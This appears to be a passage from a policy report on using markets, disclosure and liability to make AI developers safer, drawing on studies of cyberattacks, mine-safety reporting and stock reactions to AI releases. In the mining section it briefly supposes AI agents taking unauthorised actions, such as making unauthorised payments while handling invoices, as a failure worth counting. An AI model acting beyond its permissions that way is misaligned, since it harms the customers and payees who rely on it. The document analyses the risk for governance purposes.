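The change from options to shares matters because options reward risk-taking. Suppose a share trades at $100 and a risky project is equally likely to take it to $150 or $50. An option to buy the share at $100 would be worth $50 if the price rose and nothing if it fell, or $25 on average. If the company rejected the project and the share stayed at $100, the option would be worth nothing. A restricted share would be worth $100 on average either way, so it gives the chief executive no reason to take the risk.

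These results show that boards respond to an attack, but they don't show that a low share price beforehand would have had the same effect. An attack gives directors and investors the same bad news at about the same time, so the directors might have acted even if the price hadn't moved. *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the research, argues that boards learned the risk was greater than they had thought. It also finds that attacked companies were not significantly more likely to replace their chief executive.

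Shareholders' losses did seem much larger than the direct costs. In 75 cases where the shares fell, the companies lost $104 billion of market value, and Kamiya and colleagues could attribute only about 1% of that to repairs, legal penalties and other known costs. The 1% is too low because they had cost figures for only 21 of the cases, but even in those 21, known costs explained less than 7% of the loss. Choosing cases where the shares fell also makes the typical loss look larger than it is. Even so, managers who worried only about fines and legal bills would have underestimated what an attack could cost shareholders.

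Investors may also have rewarded companies for preparing. Shares fell about 4 percentage points less at companies whose boards had already been monitoring risk, although the estimate was significant only at the 10% level.

Shares in an attacked company's competitors also fell, by an average of 0.37% over three days. If an agent accident has a similar effect, the developer responsible would lose less ground to its rivals than the fall in its own share price suggests, and those rivals would have a reason to want common safety rules.

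Changes in yearly pay would have little effect on a founder who owns $20 billion of shares, as each of Anthropic's founders did at the offer price. The shares are a much stronger incentive, since a 5% fall in their price would cost each founder $1 billion. But founders also gain from anything else that raises the price, including releasing a model before a rival does.

### Mine safety records in financial filings

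The best evidence that information for investors can prevent physical harm comes from mining. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US financial reform law, required mine owners that report to the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. Under the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011), these records cover violations, penalties, legal actions and deaths. A company must also file a Form 8-K when it receives certain serious orders, including an "imminent danger order", which inspectors issue for a particularly serious safety breach.

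The law revealed almost nothing new, because the Mine Safety and Health Administration, which inspects mines for the government, already published the records on its website. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) used this to isolate the effect of putting the records in front of investors, comparing mines whose owners had to file with the SEC to mines whose owners did not.

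According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% at mines that had to report, relative to mines that did not. Labour productivity fell by 0.9%, so a company that spent $1 billion a year on labour would have had to spend about $9 million more on labour to produce the same amount.

The evidence that share prices caused the improvement is less consistent. Chicago Booth reports that the typical share price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse when a citation appeared in an 8-K as well as on the inspectorate's website, and that mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much. An earlier version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that share prices fell by an average of only 0.39% when a company disclosed an imminent danger order. *Setting Materiality Thresholds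 for ESG Disclosures* (Olsen et al., 2020) found that investors in coal companies did not react to the safety disclosures or, in most cases, to an accident that killed one miner.

Managers may have improved safety because they expected investors to react, or because they disliked signing a report that listed injuries. Government inspectors may also have scrutinized listed mine owners more closely after an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine, which belonged to a listed company, in April 2010, three months before the law passed. If so, some of the improvement measured in the comparison would be due to inspections rather than the financial reports.

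The result would be hard to repeat with agents. A large mining company has injuries every year, the law defines what counts as one, and inspectors can enter the mine to check, so investors can see whether safety improved from one year to the next. No inspectorate counts agents' unauthorised actions, and the accidents that most affect a developer's value are rare. If a developer cut its yearly chance of a disaster by 13%, from 2% to 1.74%, nobody could observe the improvement, because distinguishing the two rates statistically would take about 22,000 company-years of data at each rate.

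Minor failures are a closer parallel to mining. An agent that handles a million invoices a month may make enough unauthorised payments to be worth counting, and a company that had to publish the number each quarter could show that it was falling. Publication might have a larger effect than it did in mining, because there is no public record of these failures yet. The count would help investors judge the risk of a disaster only if disasters and minor failures have the same causes.

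### The larger reward for capability

A developer deciding how long to test a model also has to consider what happens if a rival gets ahead. Share prices suggest that falling behind can cost a developer far more than an ordinary incident.

Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, studied the stock market's reaction to news in February 2026 that Anthropic's agents could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still use. Over three days, shares in eight companies that maintain or modernise old software, including IBM and Accenture, lost an average of 6.4% relative to a group of other software companies. Shares in sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies lost 2.6%, even though cheaper modernisation should eventually help them.

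Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared two Chinese models that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, cost $2.19 for the same amount of output that cost $60 with OpenAI's o1-preview. Investors concluded that AI might need fewer chips, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17.0%. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, was not especially cheap, and its release caused the largest losses among other Chinese developers, with shares in Zhipu AI falling 35.1% and MiniMax 17.1%. Moonshot was soon reportedly seeking a stock market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion.

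| News | Whose shares | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber incidents, average in the larger studies | The victims | Less than −1% |
| Cyber incidents reported on Form 8-K, average | The victims | About −3% |
| CrowdStrike's faulty update, 2024 | CrowdStrike | About −23% |
| Anthropic's COBOL tools, February 2026 | Eight software service companies | −6.4% |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Nvidia | −17.0% |
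| Kimi K3, July 2026 | MiniMax | −17.1% |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Zhipu AI | −35.1% |

The comparison exaggerates the difference. The cyber averages include hundreds of incidents that few people remember, while researchers chose the AI releases because they were famous. CrowdStrike's outage is a fairer match for those releases, and the 23% fall in its shares is within their range. Taboga also doesn't adjust returns for market movements, and the Kimi K3 period included company earnings, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the US and Iran. Gong does adjust for other software shares, but most of the 6.4% fall came on the first of the three days, and the service companies lost only 0.9% over the other two.

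All of the AI figures are for companies that someone else's progress might hurt. They give some idea of what a developer could lose by coming second, but not of what it would gain by releasing a better model. The potential loss is more relevant to a company afraid of falling behind.

Suppose extra testing would delay a model by six weeks and add a 10% chance that the developer's shares fall 17% because a rival overtakes it. The expected cost is 1.7% of the company's value. If the testing also cut the chance of an accident as bad for the shares as CrowdStrike's from 4% to 2%, the expected gain would be less than 0.5%. For the gain to cover the cost, the testing would have to cut the chance of such an accident by more than seven percentage points. These probabilities are invented, but the example shows how a developer could price its accident risk correctly and still skip the extra testing.

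A good safety record might reduce how much a developer loses when a rival overtakes it. Alibaba and Tencent also build AI models, but their shares fell by only 0.7% and 1.3% around the release of Kimi K3. Taboga attributes this to large companies' other strengths, such as existing customers and trust. Customers who trusted a developer's agents with their bank accounts might stay for a while after a rival released a more capable agent.

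Leaders may also have reasons to hurry that don't depend on the share price. Ortutay quotes Dario Amodei's view that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a complete pause. Companies can also be cautious without pressure from a share price. OpenAI had no listed shares when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic's founders could have carried on training their next model whatever outside shareholders wanted.

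### The case for governing AI through markets

Tomei and colleagues think market pressure could influence developers much more if investors, insurers and customers had better information. Insurers would charge careful companies less, auditors would check companies' claims, large customers would set minimum standards, and investors would inspect developers and invest in the safer ones.

All of this depends on standard disclosures that outsiders can compare. For example, a developer could report each quarter how much computing power it used for training, safety work and running its models. It could also report how often it tested its models against attackers, and the results.

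Tomei and colleagues describe the effect of missing information with a formula:

λ(I) = λ₀ · e^(s · I)

Here λ₀ is how much investors would dislike risk if they knew everything, I is how much less they know than the company does, and s is how they react to missing information. If I is 1 and s is 0.5, investors act as if they disliked risk 65% more than they really do. If s is −0.5 instead, they act as if they disliked it 39% less. The paper doesn't estimate s, but whether developers will want to disclose depends on whether s is positive or negative. Nervous investors would pay more for a developer that opened its records, but investors caught up in a boom might pay less after reading them.

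The paper's examples show that financial pressure can lead businesses to reduce risk. When insurance became more expensive, owners of commercial buildings replaced their roofs to get better terms. Zoom hired outside security firms and improved its encryption after people began to question the safety of its video calls. In both cases the danger was fairly easy to understand, and the businesses knew how to reduce it.

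BP is a more mixed example. Tomei and colleagues report that the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico cost BP $65 billion in cleanup and legal settlements and cut its market value by 55%. They say investors then forced the company to disclose more and to put $5 billion a year into moving towards renewable energy. But the pressure came after the spill, and investing in renewable energy does not make an oil well safer. Investors' demands can also change. In February 2025, while the activist investor Elliott Management was pressing for higher returns, BP cut its planned spending on low-carbon energy and increased its spending on oil and gas.

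The proposal would help meet some of the four conditions for pricing more than others. It would help most with letting outsiders observe the risk, because audits and standard disclosures would reveal what developers now keep private. Standard test results would also help people estimate the size of common risks, though not of rare disasters.

The proposal does much less to make the company bear the loss. Insurers, for example, still wouldn't price harm that a developer can't be made to pay for. BP cared about the cost of the spill largely because US law made it pay. The proposal also can't ensure that investors act on what they learn, since they may be caught up in a boom or have no say in a company controlled by its founders.

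Tomei and colleagues want lighter disclosure rules for small companies. They cite research suggesting that a 200% increase in compliance costs could cut a start-up's operating margin from 13% to −7%. That is a good reason not to hold a bookkeeping start-up to the same disclosure rules as OpenAI. However, a small company can rent a powerful model and cause far more damage than it can pay for, so its size is a poor guide to how much the public needs to know.

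### Making developers bear more of the loss

Governments could supply some of what markets lack. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, argue, as Trout does, that insurers need clear liability rules first. Most proposals would either make developers pay for more of the harm their agents cause or make the risk easier to see:

| Measure | Condition it repairs | Main weakness |
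|---|---|---|
| Stricter liability | The loss reaches the company | A company can't pay more than it owns |
| Compulsory insurance | The loss reaches the company, and an insurer has to estimate it | Insurers may refuse to sell enough cover |
| Fines | The loss reaches the company even if no victim sues | Companies may hide accidents |
| Independent audits | Outsiders can observe the risk | A lenient auditor may win more business |

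Ordinary negligence law requires a victim to prove carelessness, which is difficult when only the developer knows how it trained and tested the agent. Strict liability would make the developer pay for harm its agent caused even if it had been careful. Critics reply that developers would then pay for accidents they could not have prevented, including some that customers caused by giving an agent too many permissions. They also fear that useful products would never reach the market, because developers would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. Supporters can answer that the developer is usually better placed than a stranger to prevent an accident or insure against it.

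Compulsory insurance would pay for harm that a company is too small to pay for itself. If a start-up had to carry $1 billion of cover, its victims could collect even if it went bankrupt, and the premium would give it a reason to reduce the risk. But specialist AI insurers were offering no more than $50 million per customer in 2026, so this requirement would in practice ban the start-up. Supporters might accept a ban on agents that nobody will insure, but it would also block fairly safe agents whose risk insurers can't estimate.

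Fines can cover harm that never leads to a lawsuit, such as a break-in whose victim can't prove a financial loss. To discourage carelessness, fines have to be large enough to make up for the cases regulators miss. If skipping a test saves a developer $10 million and regulators catch one case in ten, the fine has to exceed $100 million. Raising the $1 million limit on fines in California's SB 53 would give developers more reason to take care but also more reason to hide accidents. Regulators could reduce that problem by fining a company much more for hiding an accident than for reporting one.

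Hadfield and Freedman propose an audit model in which governments decide what AI systems must achieve, for example in child safety, and license several independent organisations to check that they do. These organisations would design and run the tests, and a government could withdraw their licences. Freedman runs Fathom, a group that promotes this model. Under a bill in Ohio, courts would presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if it had submitted to checks by a licensed organisation, unless the victim proved otherwise. The Illinois audit law does not give developers this benefit.

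That benefit could encourage developers to accept inspection, but it would also make some of them pay less for the harm they cause. If a victim with a $100 million claim has a 60% chance of winning and the presumption reduces this to 30%, the developer's expected payment falls from $60 million to $30 million. The public gains if inspection prevents enough accidents, but a developer that has passed has less reason to take further precautions. Checkers may also be tempted to set easy tests to attract customers. Hadfield and Freedman rely on the threat of checkers losing their licences to prevent this, so the government would need enough expertise to recognise a bad test.

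None of these measures gives outside shareholders more power over a company its founders control. They could still change its behaviour, because founders with billions of dollars in shares would lose money too when the company paid claims, premiums and fines. A legal minimum for every developer would also ease the fear of falling behind because, as Hadfield and Freedman point out, it stops less careful competitors from undercutting responsible ones.

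Amodei has asked for rules of this kind. According to Ortutay, he wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to test commercial models, and he would block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A ban would work even if investors ignored the risk, and nobody would have to estimate the cost of a disaster in dollars. Regulators would still have to set the thresholds and decide how much safety is enough. They would also have to enforce the rules on foreign developers, or American companies would still have a reason to race them.
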